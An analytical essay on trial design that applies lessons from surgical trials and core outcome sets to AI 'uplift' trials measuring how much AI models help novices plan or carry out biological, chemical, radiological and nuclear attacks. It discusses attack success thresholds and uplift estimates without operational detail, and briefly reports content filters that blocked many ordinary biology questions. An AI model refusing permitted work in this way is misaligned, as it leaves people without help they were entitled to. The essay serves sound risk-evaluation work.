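Even two measures of the same ability can give different results. In British Columbia, mothers' reports of their children's vocabulary correlated at 0.66 with the children's scores on direct language tests. Mothers who received visits reported larger vocabularies than mothers who did not, but children whom researchers tested at home scored about the same in both groups. The mothers knew whether they had received visits, which may have affected their answers. However, the home tests covered only about half the children and could have missed a gain as small as the one mothers reported.

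### Learning curves in surgery

Surgeons tend to get better at an operation with practice, so a trial of a new operation may compare beginners at the new one with experts at the old one. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis of surgical randomised controlled trials* gives the example of D2, a newer operation for stomach cancer. In a randomised trial, D2 caused more complications than the older operation, contrary to previous studies, and critics argued that the surgeons were still learning it.

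An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose the old operation has a complication rate of 15%, and a surgeon's rate with the new one after *n* operations is

10% + 20% × e<sup>−n/10</sup>

The new operation's rate starts at 30% and falls towards 10%. It averages about 19% over a surgeon's first 20 operations, so a trial of only those operations would favour the old one. A trial of the first 60 would favour the new operation, because the average falls to about 13%.

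Researchers can limit a surgical trial to surgeons with enough experience, but they need a threshold for what counts as enough. According to *A Questionnaire Elicitation of Surgeons’ Belief about Learning within a Surgical Trial*, there is often little data to justify a threshold, and researchers may leave it to each surgeon's judgment. A better rule, described in *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions*, is to admit surgeons once their results have levelled off at a standard set in advance. Even then, the pioneers of an operation may learn faster and end up better at it than most surgeons who adopt it later.

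Learning doesn't always affect the outcome that matters. *Investigating the presence of surgical learning in the Timing of Primary Surgery for cleft palate randomised trial* reports on a trial of cleft palate repair with 26 surgeons and 521 infants. The two surgeons with no experience of the technique got faster until they had done about 30 operations, but rates of fistula (a hole left in the palate) stayed stable whatever the surgeons' experience. Because only two surgeons were new to the technique, this is weak evidence that inexperience was harmless.

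Another way to address the problem is an *expertise-based trial*, in which researchers randomly assign each patient to a surgeon who specialises in one operation or the other, instead of asking every surgeon to perform both. *Surgeons’ and methodologists’ perceptions of utilising an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design* explains that this also helps recruitment, because surgeons may be reluctant to join a trial that requires an operation they rarely perform or believe is worse. *Specific barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials on medical devices* recommends the design for trials of medical devices too.

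The weakness of this design is that researchers randomise patients but not surgeons. If the specialists in the new operation are better surgeons, their patients will do better even if the operation itself is no improvement. With only a few surgeons on each side, one exceptional surgeon can also change the result. The design can show which kind of specialist a patient should see, but it can't cleanly separate the effect of the operation from the effect of the surgeon.

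### How researchers agree on core outcomes

Trials of the same disease are hard to compare if they measure different outcomes. A *core outcome set* is an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every trial of a disease should measure and report. Researchers can add other outcomes and still choose their own primary outcome.

The developers first collect candidate outcomes from earlier trials and from interviews with patients. Patients, clinicians and researchers then rate each one in Delphi rounds, usually from 1 to 9. Developers commonly keep an outcome if at least 70% of people rate it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rate it 1 to 3. A smaller group then meets to settle the remaining disagreements and approve the list.

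Applying the 70% rule to the whole panel can hide a minority's views. In a panel of 80 clinicians and 20 patients, an outcome that 72 clinicians rate highly passes even if every patient gives it a middling score. Applying the rule to each group separately prevents this. Dropout between rounds can also raise the measured level of agreement. If 65 of 100 panellists rate an outcome highly and ten of the others drop out, support rises from 65% to 72% even if nobody changes their mind. People who are very ill, or who can't read the language of the survey, may never take part.

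Most core outcome sets have no published evidence on whether trials use them. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, looked for such evidence on 337 sets and found it for only 17. The share of trials that measured a full set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis.

The core outcome set for rheumatoid arthritis dates from 1994. American and European drug regulators endorsed it in 1996 and 1998, and *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation to consider core outcome sets* suggests that this may have increased its use. This is plausible because drug companies need the regulators' approval, but there was no comparison group, so use might have grown anyway. For *In-depth qualitative interviews identified barriers and facilitators*, Hughes, Williamson and Young (2022) interviewed 13 leaders of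 British trials and identified knowing that a set exists as one of the things that helped researchers use it.

Core outcome sets have made the outcomes measured in at least one field's trials more consistent, but their wider effect is largely unknown. Even trials that fully adopt the same set won't necessarily produce comparable results, since two trials can both measure pain but use different scales or measure it at different times.

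### Five choices in an uplift trial

In their home-visiting trial, Robling and colleagues could examine the usual-care explanation only because they had counted services and visits in both groups. Uplift researchers should similarly log which sites and tools the internet-only arm uses, for how long, and how often AI-written answers appear. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a smaller uplift came from a weaker model or a more helpful internet.

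People in the arm without AI may already try less hard because they can't use it. Putting them on a waiting list for access could make this worse by giving them a reason to leave difficult work until later. Amazon's trial, in which some people planned without the model and revised with it on another day, had this risk if they knew in advance that they would get access. Researchers could instead offer both arms the same pay and an unrelated reward, and compare how many hours each arm works. In the eight-week laboratory trial, almost equal numbers in the two arms missed the attendance standard, which is reassuring about effort.

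CAST shows the risk of using a written plan as the primary outcome. Suppose that trained biologists score 70 on a plan and 40% of them succeed in the laboratory, while novices score 30 and 5% succeed. If AI raises novices' scores to 70, the correlation suggests that 40% of them will now succeed. But if training improves both plans and laboratory work while AI improves only plans, still only 5% of novices will succeed. A test of graders on harmless tasks could also check for this if participants carried out their own plans. If people with AI succeed less often than people without it whose plans scored equally well, the plan score overstates uplift. Partial progress in the laboratory can mislead in the same way. This may have happened in the eight-week trial's cloning task, where the AI arm was ahead at the milestone but not at the end.

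In surgical trials, surgeons should be past the learning curve for an operation before researchers start measuring results. An expertise-based design would be a poor choice for uplift trials, because comparing habitual AI users with people who prefer to work without AI brings back the differences in skill and motivation that random assignment is meant to remove. A run-in period before random assignment would be better, and the rule for surgeons implies that it should last until everyone's scores on harmless exercises with the AI level off. A major model update during the trial could mean that participants have to learn again. The group working without AI may need practice too. As people get used to AI, those who have to work without it will resemble surgeons performing an operation they no longer do, and some of the measured uplift will come from their being out of practice.

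Uplift trials could have a core outcome set, a minimum list of results that every trial should report whatever its primary outcome. It might include the number of people in each arm who completed the whole task, the number who reached each stage, and the hours they worked. Virologists, trial statisticians, security specialists and the officials who use the results would all need a say in the list, with the consensus rule applied to each group separately so that the largest couldn't outvote the rest. The record in medicine suggests that publishing the list would not be enough to get it used. Developers would be more likely to follow it if a regulator or a national AI institute asked for those figures whenever a company cited an uplift trial as evidence that a model was safe to release.

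## From a trial result to a judgment of risk

In the eight-week laboratory trial, 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of novices without it completed the core tasks. Deciding from this result whether a model is dangerous requires four extrapolations, each of which depends on a judgment that can't be derived from the trial's data.

| Extrapolation | What has to be true | Whose judgment it needs |
|---|---|---|
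| From the proxy to the dangerous task | AI helps about as much with one as with the other | Scientists who know the real task |
| From participants to attackers | Attackers resemble participants in skill, effort and use of AI | Specialists in terrorism, intelligence analysts |
| From the tested steps to the whole attack | Untested steps don't stop everyone, and AI's effect on them is small or known | Scientists, and people with police or military experience |
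| From this year's models and users to later ones | The effect of older models is a guide to the effect of newer ones | AI researchers, forecasters |

A range of possible effects is a better starting point than a verdict of "no significant difference". Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant effect run an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out effects beyond limits set in advance. For judging danger, only the upper limit matters. The laboratory trial, for example, ruled out a gain of 10 percentage points in the success rate but not a gain of 5.

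### How similar the proxy is to the real task

In Vaccaro and colleagues' scheme for comparing a proxy with the real task, experts rate both on 18 dimensions. Four concern the thinking involved, six the fields of knowledge, four the resources, and four the risk of the act itself, such as how easily others could detect it. If a<sub>k</sub> and b<sub>k</sub> are the two tasks' scores on dimension k, and w<sub>k</sub> is the weight that experts give that dimension, then

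similarity = Σ w<sub>k</sub>a<sub>k</sub>b<sub>k</sub> / (Σ w<sub>k</sub>a<sub>k</sub> × Σ w<sub>k</sub>b<sub>k</sub>).

A second formula turns similarity into the probability that uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the target well enough to be useful:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(0.75 + 1.59 × similarity)</sup>).

The worked example compares designing a protocol for a harmless protein with planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. Vaccaro and colleagues calculate a similarity of 0.78, which gives an 88% probability that the harmless task is a valid proxy. They made up the two coefficients for illustration, and with these values even two tasks with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of being valid proxies for each other.

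The similarity formula also needs correcting, because its result depends on the scale of the weights. The two tasks in the example have a similarity of 1.08 when the weights are equal and add up to 1, but 0.06 when each weight is 1. Cosine similarity, a standard measure that doesn't depend on this scale, gives 0.90.

Even with a better formula, the experts' weights would largely determine the answer. The two tasks are almost identical on the 14 dimensions that describe thinking, knowledge and resources, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the similarity is only 0.65 on the four risk dimensions. An expert who thinks that AI helps in the same way whatever the stakes would ignore those four, while one who thinks that secrecy and danger change how people work would weight them heavily. The target in the example is a written plan, so a high score would be weak evidence that anyone could carry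 it out.

Vaccaro and colleagues say that experts and experiments should settle the dimensions and weights. Until then, the ratings would be more useful than the formula. A trial report could list the dimensions on which experts think the proxy and the real task differ most, and whether each difference probably makes the trial overstate or understate the danger.

### Why ratios for separate steps can't simply be multiplied

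Multiplying the modest effects that a trial finds on individual steps may overstate how much AI helps with a whole attack. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raises the success rate on a "typical" laboratory task by a factor of about 1.4. Over five such steps, multiplying gives 1.4<sup>5</sup>, or 5.4, and Anthropic has treated a ratio of 5 as a significant additional risk. Over three steps, multiplying gives 2.7. This is just above the 95% interval for the laboratory trial's own sequence of three tasks, where the observed ratio was 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62).

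The probability of completing a sequence is

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

where P(step 2 | step 1) is the success rate at step 2 among people who have passed step 1. Ratios of these conditional rates can be multiplied. But trials usually report a ratio for everyone in each arm, and this is the right one to multiply only if success at one step is independent of success at the others.

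Suppose that 50% of people pass each of five steps without AI and 70% pass each with it, a ratio of 1.4. If success on each step is independent of success on the others, 3.1% complete the sequence without AI and 16.8% with it, a ratio of 5.4. If the same people pass every step, 50% complete it without AI and 70% with it, a ratio of only 1.4. Results for the separate steps would look the same in both cases.

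Success on different tasks was clearly not independent in the laboratory trial, where the same able people tended to succeed repeatedly. Multiplying the ratios for the trial's three core tasks gives about 1.6, twice the observed ratio, but the trial was too small to rule out a true ratio of 1.6 or higher.

Independence may be a better assumption for a group of attackers, because a different member could take on each step. A group with one person skilled at cell culture and another skilled at cloning doesn't need anyone skilled at both. Experts therefore have to decide whether the threat scenario involves a lone attacker or a group before they can combine the steps.

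Multiplying ratios across steps also magnifies uncertainty. The 95% credible interval for the ratio on Hong and colleagues' typical task ran from 0.74 to 2.62. If five steps share the same unknown ratio, the combined ratio could range from about 0.2 to more than 120.

The calculation would also have to cover every step, including those that no laboratory trial tests. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory side. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made a nerve agent and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but according to the article, it could have killed far more if it had known how to release the agent effectively.

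An untested step can make a large ratio almost irrelevant. In the example above, which assumed that success at each step was independent, completion rose from 3.1% to 16.8%. If only 1% of people in each arm could get past one further step, completion would rise from 0.03% to 0.17%. The ratio would still be 5.4, but the gain would shrink from almost 14 percentage points to about 0.14.

### Amazon's threshold-exceedance framework

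For Amazon's planning trial, Gupta and colleagues set out many of these judgments in a framework of "threshold exceedance criteria". Separate sets of criteria define who may take part, what the attack is, and what counts as uplift.

Amazon compared ordinary internet search with an unnamed model it had not yet released. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological parts needed at least one relevant college course but no completed degree in the field. The nuclear part had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. Most scenarios described an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties on a fixed budget, while the nuclear one concerned acquiring and moving material. Generative uplift, for plans written from scratch, was the difference in average score between people with the model and people without it. Revisionist uplift, for existing plans, was the average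 change in score when people revised their own work with the model. In at least one domain, both effects were statistically significant but in opposite directions, so measuring only one would have been misleading.

An improvement in one rating of one stage was enough for "material" uplift, provided that both effects passed the tests of significance and size. To conclude that the model provided uplift overall, Gupta and colleagues also required that experts rate at least 10% of the assisted work as expert-level, that more than 70% of assisted plans involve technical instruction from the model, and that the plans be reliable enough. They chose the 10% and 70% thresholds in discussion with experts. All four domains passed both, with 19% to 69% of assisted work rated expert-level and at least 96% of assisted plans involving technical instruction. Neither criterion uses a comparison group, so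 both measure the quality of the model's output rather than uplift.

For reliability, the experts estimated each plan's chance of success, and Gupta and colleagues compared the averages with how often known attempts had succeeded.

| Domain | Threshold, from past attempts | Technical experts' estimate | Operational experts' estimate | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% of 387 plots led to use of the weapon | 11% | 23% | No |
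| Biological | 26% of 89 plots | 7% | 25% | No |
| Radiological | 7% of 42 plots | 23% | 25% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 17% of 23 thefts or transfers, where nobody recovered the material | 8% | 14% | No |

The operational experts gave almost the same estimate for chemical, biological and radiological plans, so much of the difference between the domains came from the thresholds. Radiological plans faced the lowest threshold because past attackers had usually failed. Basing thresholds on past attacks makes sense for judging whether novices with AI would do better than past attackers, but a government trying to learn which kind of attack is most likely to succeed would want the same threshold for all of them.

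Gupta and colleagues used whichever panel's average was lower, which also affected the verdicts. For biological plans, technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% and operational experts at 19.6%. The threshold was 4%, so whether biology passed depended on which panel's average they used. Both panels rated the whole plan, so they disagreed about the same risk.

The percentages also look doubtful when compared with past attacks. The technical experts gave chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, which implies that almost every weapon delivered would cause mass casualties. Of the 214 past chemical plots that led to use of a weapon, only 11 (about 5%) caused 100 or more casualties. The scenario involved a crowded event, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

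The framework handles sequences of steps well. Experts rated each stage as if every earlier stage had succeeded, so researchers could multiply the estimates within a single plan. They would have to multiply before averaging across plans. If one plan has a 90% chance of success at each of two stages and another has a 10% chance at each, the plans succeed 41% of the time on average, but multiplying the average chances gives 25%.

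Specifying criteria in advance makes it harder to choose convenient ones after seeing the data. But experts still supply the scenario, the limits on participants, the cut-offs and nearly all the measurements. Gupta and colleagues expect that researchers will have to recalibrate the scoring rules and thresholds as models improve.

### Whose uplift matters

Gupta and colleagues excluded trained people, who can already plan an attack, because most safety policies are about whether a model enables people who otherwise couldn't. Including experts would be more likely to reduce the ratio between the trial's arms than to raise it, since experts start from a higher baseline. Gupta and colleagues also argue that including them would inflate the measured effect, but in a randomised comparison both arms would contain the same expertise.

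The better argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. The expected number of extra attacks is roughly

number of people willing to attack × increase in their chance of success.

Suppose that one person in a million is willing to attempt an attack. That is 300 novices in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 experts among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. If AI raised the experts' chance of success by 30 percentage points, it would add 0.06 expected successful attacks. Raising the novices' chance by 0.02 percentage points would add the same number.

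But this argument makes a null result in novices much less reassuring. The laboratory trial could exclude only gains above about 7 percentage points, about 350 times the gain in this example. Even if nobody could succeed without AI, a trial would need about 15,000 people with AI to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at a rate of 0.02%. The example also assumes that novices are as willing as experts and that nothing outside the laboratory would stop them.

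People who prefer to study trained users argue that these users will benefit first, because they know what to ask and can reject a wrong answer. A policy that waits for novices to succeed may therefore react years late. Some past attackers also had training. Aum Shinrikyo's members included scientists, and investigators attributed the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 to a government biodefence researcher. But Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and biological attacks are still extremely rare. This suggests that few trained people want to carry one out, though it doesn't show how much AI would help those who do.

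Whether the novices' null result extends to trained people depends on why the novices failed. If the models couldn't provide the answers, trained people would have gained little from them either. If novices asked poor questions or trusted bad advice, trained people might have gained much more. Rodriguez and colleagues found signs of both problems in the trial's transcripts, so the null result is only weak evidence about trained people.

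Evidence on trained people comes mostly from written plans. Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Mythos Preview tested a 2026 model with biologists who had doctorates. None of the human studies that Gupta and colleagues list tested experts in a laboratory. No published randomised laboratory trial has tested 2026 models with novices.

Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, writes in an article for METR that trials with teams of experts are harder to run. Such teams are harder to recruit than novices, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs more oversight. But he thinks researchers should start piloting these trials now.

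Experts also differ greatly in skill. A *crossover* trial would reduce the effect of these differences by having each person do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order. If scores on the two tasks have correlation ρ, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate arms. With a correlation of 0.6, it would need 30 experts instead of 150. However, people who start with AI may learn something that helps them in the second task, and few experts could spare the time for two long laboratory projects.

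Recent biology graduates would be a good group to study next. Amazon excluded them, Anthropic's latest trials used people with doctorates, and most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates. Graduates are much more numerous than virologists and easier to recruit, and they have enough training to notice some of a model's mistakes.

### Applying an old result to a new model

Righetti's main lesson is that a large trial takes too long to run before each release. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while four people spent over a year on the laboratory trial. By his count, four frontier models came out while it was running. He therefore proposes running a large trial about twice a year, separately from any particular release, and using it to check whether the benchmarks that companies run on every model are a good guide.

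If a trial starts every six months, lasts two months and takes another month to analyse, a model released just after one starts could be in use for nine months before researchers have results on it. Righetti accepts such delays only where a company can tighten a model's safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company can't tighten the safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded and can run themselves.

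Righetti considers a shortage of staff, especially people who are good at running operations, a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark is cheap to run again, but models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks within months, and after that the scores no longer help to rule out danger. He adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving participants another model is easy. This holds if everyone in the AI arm can use all the models, but measuring each model's effect separately would require another arm and perhaps 75 more people.

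People may also get better at using the same model over time, but Righetti isn't sure that underuse made the trial's result too low. For example, about 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image, and researchers don't yet know whether uploading one would have helped.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

U = β<sub>1</sub>B<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>B<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>n</sub>B<sub>n</sub>

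Here U is the uplift ratio, each B is a benchmark score, and researchers estimate each β from earlier trials. They would run a new trial only as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold. But estimating each β would require many trials of the same task. The closest to a series in Vaccaro and colleagues' list is three results from Anthropic for plans to reconstruct a virus, with ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Three results are barely enough to fit a line to one benchmark, and written plans may not predict laboratory success.

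How well a new model answers the questions that novices asked might be a better predictor than its benchmark scores, because the models that gave participants bad advice in 2025 had high benchmark scores.

### What forecasters would infer from a fivefold uplift

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to judge a risk directly from a trial result. They defined the risk as a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, from a deliberate or accidental release, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The forecasters then imagined someone repeating the laboratory trial in 2026 with newer models.

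| Novices with AI who succeed in the imagined trial | Median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, against 5% without AI | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift would thus be associated with roughly twice the likelihood of an outbreak. Uplift in novices would not necessarily cause the whole increase, because models that helped novices that much would probably also give more help to professionals, including careless ones. Blocking novices' access might therefore not bring the risk back down.

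The three forecasts lie close to a straight line, at 0.2% plus 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of novice success. One interpretation is that the forecasters attributed about two thirds of the 0.3% to accidents, states and other causes that don't depend on novices. The rest would then rise in proportion to the novices' success rate, from 0.1% to 0.5%. This would explain why a fivefold uplift would only double the total.

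Nobody can check these numbers against experience, because at 0.3% a year there is a 97% chance of no such outbreak in ten years, and at 0.7% the chance is still 93%. The differences between forecasters were also much larger than the doubling. Before they knew the trial's result, the middle half of their forecasts for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed later, but by then they had seen one another's answers.

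The median forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. Before learning the result, forecasters gave a median estimate that 27% of novices with AI would succeed, and a median outbreak risk of 0.3%. For the imagined trial, however, their median risk was 0.3% at a success rate of only 5%, and 0.7% at a rate of 25%. Each median can reflect different people's views, so individual forecasters may have been consistent, but a policymaker can't treat the medians as one coherent view.

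When the forecasters learned the real result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices, so a larger change might have been reasonable, unless they thought the risk came mainly from other sources. The survey fairly supports the conclusion that informed people regard the trial as relevant to the risk. But multiplying the extra 0.4 points by 100,000 deaths and presenting the resulting 400 expected deaths as a measured effect of uplift would be a mistake.

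### How developers use this evidence

Gupta and colleagues compared the wording of safety frameworks that companies published between 2023 and 2026. Companies revise these documents often, but their thresholds differ enough that one trial can't show whether a model meets all of them. Amazon's and OpenAI's thresholds concerned people without expertise, while Anthropic's 2023 policy referred to people with an undergraduate background. Amazon's limits on participants may only partly cover that group. Meta's framework compared its model with textbooks, the internet and existing AI. The laboratory trial can't show whether a model meets that standard, because its comparator arm had no AI.

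Amazon was also the only one of these companies to say explicitly that a model must help people "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. The quoted thresholds use words such as "significantly" instead of numbers, so a company's staff have to decide how large an effect meets the threshold. Anthropic did so when it chose its ratios of 2.8 and 5.

Companies often use the evidence to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be and who may bypass them. After its trial, Amazon changed its model's training and its content filters for radiological topics. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions, then reduced these mistaken blocks by about 85% in August 2026 and began giving vetted life scientists more access in September. Anthropic justified the safeguards by saying that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some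 highly complex biological tasks. That claim concerns the model's own ability and doesn't quantify how much better people do with its help.

Anthropic's approach is reasonable if a trial would take too long. Righetti likewise advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good filters take months to develop and early use helps developers reduce mistaken refusals. He also wants companies to think in advance about which results would make them turn the safeguards on. Publishing that threshold as a number would let outsiders see whether a company kept to it.

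The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab may not produce much of the missing evidence. According to the government announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The announcement does not mention uplift trials. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing, model credits and access to models, and Anthropic is contributing up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Neither contribution would directly pay for participants or laboratory time.

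The AI Security Institute, which already tests models, seems a more likely place for such trials. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that it will get another £120 million. (The article prints the sums in euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds.)
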